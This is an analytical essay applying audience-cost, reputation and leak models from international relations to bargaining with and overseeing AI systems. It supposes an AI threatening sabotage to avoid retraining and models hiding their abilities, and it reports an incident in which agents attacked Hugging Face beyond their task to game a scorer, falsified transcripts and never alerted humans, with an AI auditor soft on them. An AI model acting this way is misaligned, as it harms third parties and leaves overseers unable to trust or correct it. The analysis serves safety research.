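The theory comes from *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994), which models a crisis as a contest of endurance. At each moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation has lasted.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a leader gains 60 if the rival gives way and 0 by conceding at once. War would be worth −20 to a reluctant leader and +10 to a determined one. If there were no penalty for backing down, a reluctant leader would lose nothing by making threats, and the rival would ignore them.

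Now suppose that a leader who backs down loses 5 for every week the confrontation has lasted. After two weeks he would lose 10, so a reluctant leader would bluff for that long only if he thought the rival had a better than one-in-seven chance of giving way. Some reluctant leaders therefore drop out early, and the rival becomes more confident that those who stay in are determined.

After four weeks, backing down means a loss of 20, which is as bad as war. Beyond that point, even a reluctant leader who was bluffing when he made the threat would rather carry it out than back down. If both leaders pass this point before either learns how determined the other is, they go to war.

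A leader whose cost rises by 10 a week reaches that point in two weeks instead of four. Fearon concludes that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. He suggests that democracies have stronger audiences and can therefore signal their intentions more clearly. In his model, publicly known differences in military strength have no direct effect on which side backs down once a crisis has begun, because leaders already considered them when deciding whether to start it.

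The mechanism works only if someone other than the rival can punish the leader. Fearon compares the arrangement to a wage contract. If the public could set its leader's terms of employment in advance, it would want to commit itself to punishing him for escalating and then backing down. The leader would bear the punishment, but the country would benefit because his threats would work better abroad.

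Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, breaks the theory down into five assumptions:

1. Backing down in a crisis costs a leader something on top of losing whatever is in dispute.
2. This cost increases as the crisis escalates.
3. It can become so large that the leader prefers war.
4. The leader has no other way to coerce the opponent.
5. The threat does not make it more costly for the opponent to concede.

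Fearon's model assumes the first three. As Slantchev says, it is surprisingly hard to explain why a self-interested public would punish a leader for backing down. Voters might think the bluff was worth trying, or be glad it didn't end in war.

### Do publics punish empty threats?

People say in surveys that they would punish a leader who makes a threat and backs down. Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) used experiments within opinion polls and found these audience costs under a wide range of conditions. They were larger when the leader had escalated further, and especially clear among politically active citizens. Trager and Vavreck's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011) found that the costs can be large enough that a president would sometimes prefer to fight a war he won't win, which is the third assumption on Slantchev's list.

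The same effect is much harder to find in real crises. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states, and studied most closely the ones that the theory should have explained most easily. They found hardly any evidence for the theory, and no clear case where a public that had opposed military action before a threat punished its leader for not following through.

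The Suez crisis of 1956 is the clearest test of what happens to a government when its bluff fails. After Egypt's president, Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt. After the invasion, Britain and France gave both sides twelve hours to withdraw from the canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops in. When Nasser refused, they bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force. The United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to credit, and Britain and France began to withdraw on 6 November.

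British voters hardly punished the prime minister, Eden, for issuing an ultimatum and then failing to enforce it. In early November, 44 percent thought the military action was wrong and 37 percent approved. A few days after the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with how Eden had handled the situation. He resigned in January because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. The French prime minister's approval rose. Critics attacked Eden for using force and for lying to Parliament about the deal with Israel, but few seem to have minded the unenforced ultimatum.

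Public accountability may even have weakened Eden's threat. One of Nasser's advisers said that Nasser dropped his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war after seeing films of a huge antiwar rally in London.

American voters punished President Carter over the hostages Iranian students seized at the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. He threatened military action in April 1980, but abandoned a rescue attempt a week later and did not attack. However, 58 percent of Americans already thought in January, before the threat, that he should have taken stronger action. Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters disliked a weak policy, and they found no direct complaints about the gap between his words and his actions. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no pollster asked about that gap.

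The border dispute that led to the 1962 war between India and China looks more like what Fearon described. India's prime minister, Nehru, published his uncompromising letters to China and reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave up territory. But both he and the Indian public had reasons to refuse a compromise that were unrelated to keeping his word. Nehru had favoured a hard line all along, and the public, which had heard no other assessment, believed that China was the aggressor and that India would win.

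Snyder and Borghard also found that leaders rarely make threats so clear that they can't back down. Leaders warn of "grave consequences" without saying what or when. They can also claim that circumstances have changed. The Reagan administration backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there.

Historians may find few examples of leaders being punished for failed bluffs because leaders who expect severe punishment avoid bluffs that might fail. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) mentions that some researchers therefore call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. Snyder and Borghard answer that the theory requires leaders to take a real risk of punishment, and that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, so we can look at what happens to them.

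Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, doubt that case studies can settle this. A leader who made a public threat to tie his own hands would be unwise to write that down, because the public might not punish him for backing down if it found out. He might also have acted on instinct. A lack of documents is therefore weak evidence that he had no such plan. This is a fair criticism of attempts to infer leaders' motives, but it is a weaker objection to the evidence from the polls after Suez.

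The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied earlier great-power crises and was also sceptical. *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, a set of course notes, reports that he chose crises that involved at least one democratic power and ended without war. In Slantchev's summary, Trachtenberg argued that democratic leaders avoid committing themselves in public, that their opponents ignore such commitments anyway, and that other factors better explain the outcomes.

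Slantchev thinks the first two claims conflict. Leaders would avoid public commitments only if breaking them did political damage, and in that case their opponents should notice. He also finds support for the theory in Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911, for example, the German foreign secretary, Kiderlen, stirred up nationalist feeling during a dispute with France over Morocco, and the German government suffered serious political damage at home when it accepted a humiliating settlement.

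The conflict is less serious than Slantchev suggests, because a leader usually knows much more about his own country's politics than foreigners do. Snyder and Borghard cite research showing that people tend to see a rival as more united than it is. Some scholars think Mao did not understand India's pluralist politics and took criticism in its press as a sign of what its government was doing. A leader could be trapped by his public without his opponent realising it, and he would then face the domestic consequences but gain no credibility.

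Slantchev and Trachtenberg agree that other factors explain many crises better and that Fearon's claim about democracies is open to question. The model doesn't require the audience to be voters. Jessica Weeks, whom Gartzke and Lupu cite on this, argued in 2008 that autocrats can face audience costs if other members of the regime can remove them and foreigners can see this. Soviet officials removed Khrushchev in 1964 with the help of a secret police force that he did not control. North Korea's Kim Il Sung faced no such danger.

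Weeks examined disputes from 1946 to 1999 and estimated that states responded with military action to about 27 percent of challenges from single-party regimes, the same as for democracies. The figure was 48 percent for regimes built around one man. Audience costs could explain the difference, but other states may have resisted these rulers more often for some other reason.

Audience costs probably exist but seldom decide a crisis. They seem large enough to make leaders choose their words carefully. A threat is more believable when the government clearly has the power to carry it out, something important at stake, and a public that already supports the policy.

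### When the other side does the punishing

If an AI system's bluff fails, its developer might retrain it, shut it down or refuse to make deals with it later. These penalties could be much worse than losing an election. But they have a different effect, because the developer imposing them is also the party the system was bargaining with.

Suppose an AI system threatens to sabotage its developer's computers unless the developer lets it keep running. Its payoffs are the same as the reluctant leader's: 60 if the developer gives way, 0 if it makes no threat, and −20 if it carries out the sabotage. The developer refuses. If the system backs down, the developer retrains it anyway, which lowers the system's payoff by 30.

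An audience cost of 30 would have made the reluctant leader fight. The same penalty doesn't make the AI system carry out its threat, because the developer would retrain it whether it did so or backed down. Sabotage is now worth −50 and backing down −30, so the system still prefers to back down by 20, as it did without the penalty. A larger penalty makes no difference if it applies equally to both choices. The developer would prefer to punish sabotage more severely, since it wants the system to back down.

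Retraining discourages the system from bluffing. A bluff is now worth trying only if the chance that the developer will give way is better than one in three. A determined system, for which sabotage was worth +10 before the penalty, needs only a one-in-four chance. So threats become rarer, and a threat becomes slightly better evidence that the system is determined. But making a threat gives the system no additional reason to carry it out.

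Fearon's lesson fails for AI systems that answer only to the humans they bargain with, because this difference removes something the mechanism needs. We shouldn't expect such a system to make its threats believable by making them in public. If Snyder and Borghard are right, though, this is a small loss. Humans could still judge a threat by whether the system has the means to carry it out and would benefit from doing so, which is mostly how governments seem to judge each other's threats.

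When humans negotiate with an AI, the absence of political debate might matter more than the absence of audience costs. Kenneth Schultz, whose work Snyder and Borghard draw on, argues that a democracy's threat is more believable if the opposition party supports it, because the opposition has reasons to object to a bad policy. Nasser could see that the Labour Party opposed Eden's threat. A single AI system has no opposition party for humans to watch.

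Audience costs are also irrelevant when an AI system feigns weakness, because it has made no threat to back down from. The developer's penalty then works as an ordinary deterrent, like the threat of being halted in Mohseni's game.

An AI system might find a substitute for an outside audience, such as a deposit of money that a third party would keep if the system broke its word. The system would need to own the money, and someone would have to enforce the arrangement. A court might enforce a deposit that backed a promise to do honest work, but it would be very unlikely to enforce one that backed a threat of sabotage. Deposits would therefore make an AI system's promises more credible but add little credibility to its threats.

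### Reputation across copies and successors

Fearon allowed that reputation can also keep a party honest if the party expects to bargain again. For an AI system, this depends on whom humans blame for a lie and whether the system cares what happens to those they blame.

If one copy of a model lies, humans have good reason to distrust the others, because all the copies have the same weights and another copy would probably do the same thing in the same situation. A diplomat's lie is much weaker evidence about his colleagues. The inference between copies is still imperfect, because they receive different instructions and information. If a copy lied after a user told it to win a negotiation by any means, that is weak evidence about a copy that is checking someone's tax return.

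A new model has different weights, so its predecessor's record is a poorer guide to how it will behave. The developer may have used similar data and methods, which would be a reason to expect similar behaviour, but the developer may also have changed the training because the old model lied. A buyer would want to know what the developer changed and whether anyone tested the result.

None of this gives a copy a reason to protect the reputation it shares unless it cares about later deals, including those that other copies make. Suppose each honest deal is worth 10 to a model and a successful lie is worth 30 more than an honest deal, but the lie always comes out afterwards and ends all future deals. The model then does better by being honest only if it expects more than three further deals. If the developer has a fixed chance of replacing the model after each deal, that chance has to be below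 25 percent.

A known replacement date makes the problem worse. In the last deal before that date, the model has no future deals to lose, so humans have no reason to trust it. The model would then have nothing to gain by being honest in the previous deal either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. An uncertain date avoids this. Democracies have a mild version of the problem when leaders are about to leave office and no longer fear the voters.

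A model that cared about its successor would have more reason to be honest. Suppose it expects only two more deals, worth 20 in total, so it would gain more from a lie worth 30. If its successor can expect 20 deals, worth 200 in total, and the model values the successor's gains at a tenth of its own, those deals add another 20. The future is then worth 40 to the model, more than the lie. This works only if humans would hold the lie against the successor rather than give each new model a fresh start.

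States have an advantage here because they usually outlast their leaders, and other governments still hold them to their treaties after those leaders are gone. Nobody yet knows whether AI models will care about their successors, and a model's assurance that it does would be weak evidence, since a model that didn't care could say the same thing.

### Paying an AI system to tell the truth

Some researchers want to give AI systems something to gain from being honest. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes proposals to offer a misaligned model money or computing time if it works in good faith or reveals its own misconduct. The philosopher Will MacAskill argues that such a model might prefer a deal to attempting a takeover. This is most plausible for a model that is capable enough to try but can't be confident of succeeding.

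Peter Salib, a law professor, thinks the present arrangement leaves AI systems with no peaceful way to get what they want: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." He would give them some of the rights corporations have, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, whether or not they are conscious. A system that owned property would have more use for money. It would also have a reason to keep its side of a deal, because it could expect to gain from trading with humans again. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agrees that rights would make deals easier to enforce over time but doesn't think they are strictly necessary.

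A deal could also change a capable system's reasons for hiding its abilities. In Mohseni's game, with a test that catches 80 percent of hiders, hiding was worth 1 to the system and performing honestly was worth nothing. A reward worth 2 for honest performance would be enough if the system was sure to receive it. The developer would have to offer more to a system that trusted it less. If the system thought it had only a one-in-five chance of receiving the reward, the reward would have to be worth more than 5.

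Developers often test models in invented situations without telling them, and Pan notes that they have a particularly strong incentive to trick a model into revealing that it is misaligned. A model that has learned about such tests could reasonably treat any offer as another test. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research, with Mia Taylor and Max Dalton, proposes that companies adopt formal honesty policies. A company would mark real offers with a label that it never used falsely, and compensate models it had deceived in safety tests. It would have to give up some useful tests, or at least run them without the label.

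In one experiment, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic tested whether letting the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do would keep it from lying to them. In some cases they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to pass its objections on to Fish, who works on the welfare of models. The experiment shows that a model can respond to an offer, but gives no sign that the payment mattered. The model may have valued being heard, or it may have learned in training that it should raise objections.

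Pan argues that it doesn't matter whether a model really wants anything, as long as its behaviour changes in response to incentives. Responding to incentives is enough for a single exchange that humans can check, such as paying for evidence that a model tampered with a safety test. A promise about future behaviour needs more, because the model has to keep responding to the same incentives after it has been paid. It is also unclear whom a deal binds, because if a developer makes one with a single copy in one conversation, the other copies may not know about it and have no reason to honour it.

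Payment could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to expose. If a company paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a model might learn to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. The company could limit this by paying only for misconduct from before it announced the offer, though it would need reliable dates. Salib notes that a model that confesses invites its developer to change or withdraw it, so it might lose more than it was paid. The offer would have to make up for that loss too, perhaps with a promise about what the developer will do to the model afterwards.

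### Human threats and promises to an AI

Humans would still have elections and courts when they bargained with an AI system, so the theory of audience costs could still apply to their side. In many deals, the developer would also outlast the model. Later models may learn from public records whether the developer paid earlier ones, so it has more reason to protect its reputation than a model that is about to be replaced.

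Voters might do little to keep a government honest with an AI system. The British public approved of Eden's retreat from his own ultimatum, so a public that feared an AI system would probably forgive a government for breaking a promise to the system. Courts would be more dependable if the law let an AI system, or a person acting for it, sue over a broken contract. A judge can enforce a contract that most voters would like the government to break, which is one of the stronger arguments for Salib's proposal.

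Threats against an AI system would have the same weakness as Eden's ultimatum. Suppose a government publicly threatened to shut down a widely used system unless the system revealed what it was hiding. Hospitals and businesses that relied on it would object, and opposition parties might take their side. If the system could read the news, it would have as much reason to doubt the threat as Nasser had when he watched the crowd in Trafalgar Square.

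## Leaks from bureaucracies and leaks from groups of AI copies

A government's deception can fail before any rival challenges it, because someone who knows the truth may tell. This seems especially likely when the deception needs many people, so a rival who has heard of no leak may conclude that there is no deception. If a thousand copies of a model were hiding something from their developer, the developer might reason the same way. Whether this reasoning would be sensible depends on how well states have kept large secrets and on why those secrets came out.

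### Two secret weapons programmes

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. It destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, and Britain proposed a worldwide treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal until 1971, then helped write the final text of the 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Soviet government decided to build a large programme based on new biotechnology at about the time the Americans were giving up theirs.

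Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes nearly 50 Soviet institutes and production facilities that worked on biological weapons under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of agriculture and health, and a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. The Ministry of Defence had five more facilities. Biopreparat alone, founded in 1974, employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. The Soviet Union and then Russia broke the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades, and other governments learned the programme's full size only when senior scientists defected. Vladimir Pasechnik went to Britain in 1989, and Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, went to the United States in 1992.

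Western governments had suspected a biological weapons programme long before that. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while Western observers cited the outbreak as evidence of a weapons programme. But Pasechnik described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected, so the Soviet Union had hidden the programme's size much more successfully than its existence.

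Even the defectors couldn't answer everything. *Nuclear blindness*, a review of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, says that after Alibekov's defection the American and British governments were certain enough to challenge Russia openly as late as 1993. They still didn't know what had happened to the work in military facilities that Western experts hadn't been able to visit, or to the stored cultures that Russia could have used to grow new weapons.

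The Soviet government faced the opposite problem, because it was looking for an American programme that no longer existed. In the late 1960s the United States had spread false information implying that it had a secret biological weapons programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of research by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports their view that this may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Once the American programme had ended, there was none for a defector to reveal, but a suspicious government could also take the lack of defectors as a sign that the Americans were good at keeping secrets.

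Germany kept its secret for a much shorter time. The Treaty of Versailles had severely limited its armed forces after the First World War. In 1921 the German military began to cooperate secretly with Soviet Russia, and the two countries later manufactured weapons that the treaty banned and trained with them. Germany's secret military work became public in 1926, and the cabinet resigned.

Germany had opposition parties and a critical press, which the Soviet Union lacked, and this probably helps explain why Germany's secret lasted about five years and the Soviet Union's about seventeen. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, though. Exposure also did little to Germany's plans, because a leak hurts a deceiver only if someone with the power to respond believes it and acts. The next cabinet cooperated with the military to keep quiet about its banned activities. In 1931 a court sentenced the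 editor Carl von Ossietzky and the journalist Walter Kreiser to 18 months in prison for revealing that the army was secretly building an air force.

### A formula for leaks

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of how secrets fail. Grimes wanted to show that the plots alleged in some popular conspiracy theories, such as NASA faking the moon landings, would involve too many people to stay secret for long.

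Let N be the number of people who know the secret, and let p be the chance that any one of them reveals it in a given year, whether deliberately or by accident. The chance that all N stay silent for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a steady yearly rate of exposure. The chance that the secret is out after t years is then

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

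He estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. For each, he assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out. Solving for p gave about 4.1 in a million for the NSA, 4.2 in a million for Tuskegee and 245 in a million for the FBI. He used the lowest figure to give conspiracies the best chance of staying secret.

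With p rounded to 4 in a million and N at 40,000, the yearly rate for the Soviet programme is 1 − (1 − 0.000004)^40,000, or about 0.148. The chance of exposure over the 17 years from the convention to Pasechnik's defection is then 1 − exp(−17 × 0.148), or 92 percent. It passes 50 percent in less than five years. If 30,000 people knew, the chance after 17 years is 85 percent.

Under the model, this secret had an 8 percent chance of lasting as long as it did, so its survival doesn't refute the model. But estimating p from the Soviet case, by the method Grimes used on his three cases, gives about one in a million, a quarter of the figure he treated as an extreme lower bound.

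The most serious weakness is that Grimes could only estimate p from secrets that came out. Suppose 50 secrets each have a 90 percent chance of coming out within a generation, and another 50 each have a 10 percent chance. About 45 of the first group and 5 of the second will come out, so nine in ten of the exposed secrets will have been badly kept, although only half of all the secrets were. Grimes accepts that his estimate may be too high for this reason. He replies that his other assumptions push it down, since he counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about the surveillance when far fewer probably did. Nobody can tell whether the two errors cancel out, because the secrets that haven't come out can't be counted.

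The choice of N, the number of people who know the secret, matters just as much. A bureaucracy can divide work so that most employees never learn what it is for. If only one in ten of Biopreparat's 40,000 staff understood its purpose, the chance of exposure within 17 years drops from 92 percent to 24 percent.

The formula also gives odd results for very large groups. Its yearly rate can't exceed 1, so it gives a secret shared by ten million people a 37 percent chance of surviving the first year. Multiplying together each person's chance of staying silent in each year avoids this problem. For the Soviet programme, this only raises the chance of exposure from 92 to 93 percent.

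Holding p constant is a bigger simplification. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, in which Grimes applies the model again, describes the process as memoryless, meaning a secret that has lasted 16 years is as likely to leak as a new one. In practice, how likely insiders are to leak depends on their circumstances. Soviet scientists had little chance to leave the country and faced severe punishment for talking, and Pasechnik defected in the year that communist governments across Eastern Europe began to fall.

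Finally, the model assumes that one leak ends a conspiracy, which was not true of Germany in 1926. It also leaves out discovery by outsiders, who noticed the deaths in Sverdlovsk. With so many doubtful inputs, the percentages are not reliable forecasts, but the model still shows what the lesson "large conspiracies leak" depends on.

### What changes when the conspirators are copies

In Grimes's model, a secret shared by many people is likely to leak because each of them has a separate chance of talking. This is a reasonable approximation for officials, who differ in conscience, ambition and grievances, so a large organisation is likely to contain someone who will speak out. At the FBI, at least 26 of 28 hair analysts gave misleading testimony, but one scientist, Frederic Whitehurst, wrote hundreds of letters of complaint to his superiors and eventually exposed the problem.

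A thousand copies of a model may not contain anyone like him, because they all have the same weights. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting what the group is doing, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.99^1,000, or about 4 in 100,000, so a report is almost certain. But if all 1,000 share one disposition, and there is a 1 percent chance that it is a disposition to report, then either they all report or none of them does. The chance of a report is then 1 percent, the same as with a single agent.

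Real copies should fall between these extremes, because they have different instructions and information and their outputs are usually somewhat random. If 1,000 agents behaved like 20 independent groups, with every agent in a group making the same decision, the chance of a report would be 18 percent.

The effect of running more copies therefore depends on what a figure like 1 percent describes. If a model reports wrongdoing in one run in a hundred, for reasons that vary unpredictably from run to run, then at least one of a thousand copies will almost certainly report it. If the 1 percent is instead our estimate of the chance that training produced a model that reports wrongdoing, running more copies doesn't make a report more likely, because they are all the same sort of model.

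The historical lesson that large conspiracies leak depends on differences among the people in them, and adding more copies of one model may add very little difference. Goldstein applies the same argument about war to a swarm of identical agents and a union of different systems. But a union of systems with different training would leak more like a bureaucracy, while a swarm of identical agents might keep secrets that no bureaucracy could.

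Shared dispositions can also make secrecy impossible. A single report can expose a secret, and if the copies are disposed to report, the first one to find out will tell someone. A developer that trains a model to report wrongdoing gives every copy that disposition, which no government can do with 40,000 officials.

The copies' shared disposition is an advantage only if the training works. If a developer is 90 percent sure that it has produced a model that reports, there is a 10 percent chance that a thousand copies will all stay silent. With a thousand independent agents that each had a 90 percent chance of reporting, the chance of them all staying silent would be practically zero. For any given average chance of reporting, a shared disposition can only lower the chance that at least one reports.

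Developers could recover some of the missing variety by making different models work together. If three models each had a 90 percent chance of reporting and their dispositions were unrelated, all three would fail to report only one time in a thousand. In practice, developers use similar data and methods, so the models' dispositions would be somewhat related and the chance that none of them reports would be higher.

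### What agents did in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents had the chance to tell someone what they were doing, and many of them recognised that it was wrong. The best account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt joined them from Redwood.

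OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and intended each to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

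This was an evaluation that went wrong, and the agents weren't bargaining with anyone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its exercises can't be solved in the intended way. Agents given an impossible exercise looked for other ways to pass, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The investigators found much reasoning about how to fool the scorer but only rare, weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how copies would behave if they had lasting aims that conflicted with ours, but better evidence on the narrower question of whether any copy will speak up when the group does something wrong.

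Many agents understood that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Even so, of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in.

A few objected, to varying degrees:

- One agent recognised what another was doing as malicious and decided to take no part. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version on the forum LessWrong, asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it.
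- One agent had the means to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and held back because of the ethical risk, but it carried on with other parts of the attack.
- One agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to some data, and asked the group for permission. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that issued the veto appears to have been one of the leading attackers.

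None of the agents alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to search about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. They found only three to six cases where an agent considered telling people. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their job. Others saw no way to report because they were running without a human to talk to. Another agent noticed an exposed private key and called urgently for containment, but it sent the call to the other agents.

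A reporting channel might have helped, and it would take little effort to give every agent an address for reporting problems and an instruction to use it. But this might not have been enough, because the agents that complained of having no way to report problems didn't look for one, although they searched persistently for ways to get a better score.

If each of the 1,300 agents had had an independent 1 percent chance of alerting someone, the chance of no alert would have been about two in a million. By a statistical rule of thumb, an event that never happens in n independent trials probably has a true rate below 3/n, which here is about 0.2 percent. But the agents were copies of only two models in much the same situation, so their choices can't be treated as independent. The result is strong evidence about those two models in July, but much weaker evidence about the next model.

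We also can't conclude that copies keep secrets better than people do. The chance that any of 1,200 people would reveal a secret within five days is less than one in 10,000 by Grimes's lowest estimate of p, and only 0.4 percent by his highest. Under his model, we would therefore expect human conspirators to have stayed silent too. The comparison is a little unfair, because these agents did far more in five days than a person could and may have had correspondingly more chances to report, but nobody knows how much human time an agent's day is equivalent to.

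The agents' decisions weren't independent, partly because they shared weights. Their reasoning suggests that they also influenced each other by reading each other's messages, as people in a group do. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A copy working alone, or one that had watched another refuse, might have behaved differently.

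Some agents volunteered for risky experiments to help the group, though these were likely to make them fail their own exercises. One hesitated because it still had a large budget left, but agreed after others pressed it. The investigators noticed no free-riding. A government usually has to pay or threaten the people who keep its secrets, but these agents cooperated without either.

The copies had the same weights but still quarrelled over details. They ignored one another's instructions and overwrote one another's work, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, they introduced a way to prove who had sent a message. However, none of them told a human about the attack.

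### Records in place of informers

Although no agent informed on the group, the investigators could reconstruct most of what it had done. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they had the agents' messages and transcripts, including the reasoning each agent had written down. No foreign government ever had comparable records of Biopreparat. A developer that keeps records can discover what a thousand copies did even if none of them reports it, and it may also be able to examine the model's internal workings.

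Records are useful only if they are accurate. Agents had falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts. As far as the investigators could tell, all of these falsifications were small tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out cases they had missed.

Someone also has to read the records in time. Hugging Face shut out the remaining attackers on 13 July, but most of the agents had already stopped by then, for reasons the investigators never established. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators relied on AI agents to do most of the reading.

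The AI readers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case failed to say clearly that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that Sol was lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. If copies of a model don't report each other while they work, it is risky to assume that another copy will do so as an auditor. It would be safer to use a model with different training and have people check a sample of its findings.

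The investigators also depended on the company they were investigating. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove information that wasn't public, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They admit that some decisions about wording were affected by their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. Another reader on LessWrong thought OpenAI's terms were far too restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. A developer can use its own records instead of an informer, but the public still has to rely on the developer to share them or on an employee to leak them.

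### Human plans are easier to read

Large conspiracies among people are still hard to keep secret, because people haven't become any more alike. Suppose 5,000 employees of a company knew of a secret plan to restrict one of its models. The chance that the plan would come out within a year is 2 percent by Grimes's lowest estimate of p and 51 percent by his highest. If it came out, a model with access to the news could read about it. People who wanted to know the model's plans, however, couldn't count on one of its copies to reveal them.

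Researchers also publish much of what they intend to do, so that others can check and improve it. The agents in the July incident had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym. They concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that got its answer in an unintended way.

The agents were wrong, because OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. The published description was an accidental bluff that made the humans' defences look stronger than they were. It didn't deter the agents from cheating, and they responded with a large collective effort to defeat the nonexistent check, much as the opponent in Slantchev's model arms when she believes the challenger is strong.

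A promise to pay a model for honest work is useful only if models know about it, so a company has good reason to publish it. But a hidden test, like the American CANOPY WING programme, becomes much less useful once the other side understands it. A company could publish its promises and keep the details of its tests secret, but this works only as long as nobody who designed the tests talks about them.

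## Inspection of arsenals, cables and model weights

Governments can intercept a rival's messages, photograph its bases or send in inspectors. A developer can examine an AI system much more closely, because it holds the model's weights (the stored numbers that determine how the model behaves) and can record the model's internal activity as it runs. If those records revealed all the information the model had about its own strength and aims, none of that information would be private, and the model could neither bluff nor feign weakness.

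Governments have sometimes learned through inspection what a rival would settle for or how many weapons it had. They have found it much harder to establish that a rival was hiding nothing.

### Japan's telegrams, Soviet missiles and Iraq's missing weapons

In November 1921 the major naval powers met in Washington to limit their fleets. The United States proposed that Japan should have six tons of battleships for every ten American tons, and the Japanese delegates held out for seven. They didn't know that an American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading their telegrams. On 28 November their government told them to try for 6.5 and, if they had no choice, to accept 6 in return for a freeze on fortifications in the Pacific. The Americans insisted on 6, and Japan accepted that figure and got the freeze.

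In Fearon's terms, the telegram showed the Americans where Japan's end of the bargaining range lay. It was good evidence because Tokyo had written it for its own delegates, who couldn't negotiate properly without knowing the truth. Such telegrams were good evidence only while Japan didn't know about the codebreakers, and Yardley described the episode in a book in 1931. The telegram's effect is uncertain, since the Americans had proposed 6 before they read it and might have got it anyway.

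The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev bluffed about how many missiles his country had. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach America and launched the satellite Sputnik. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and he used that impression when he threatened the Western position in Berlin. American U-2 spy planes found little sign of the missiles, but they had photographed only part of the country, so the missiles might have been elsewhere. In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate from 50–100 launchers to 10–25, which was still too high. A month later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, made clear in a speech that Washington knew it was ahead.

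Launch sites for these early missiles were large and fixed, so anyone with photographs of enough of the country could count them. The Americans couldn't predict from the count what Khrushchev would do next. In 1962 he sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he was partly trying to make up for the shortage at home.

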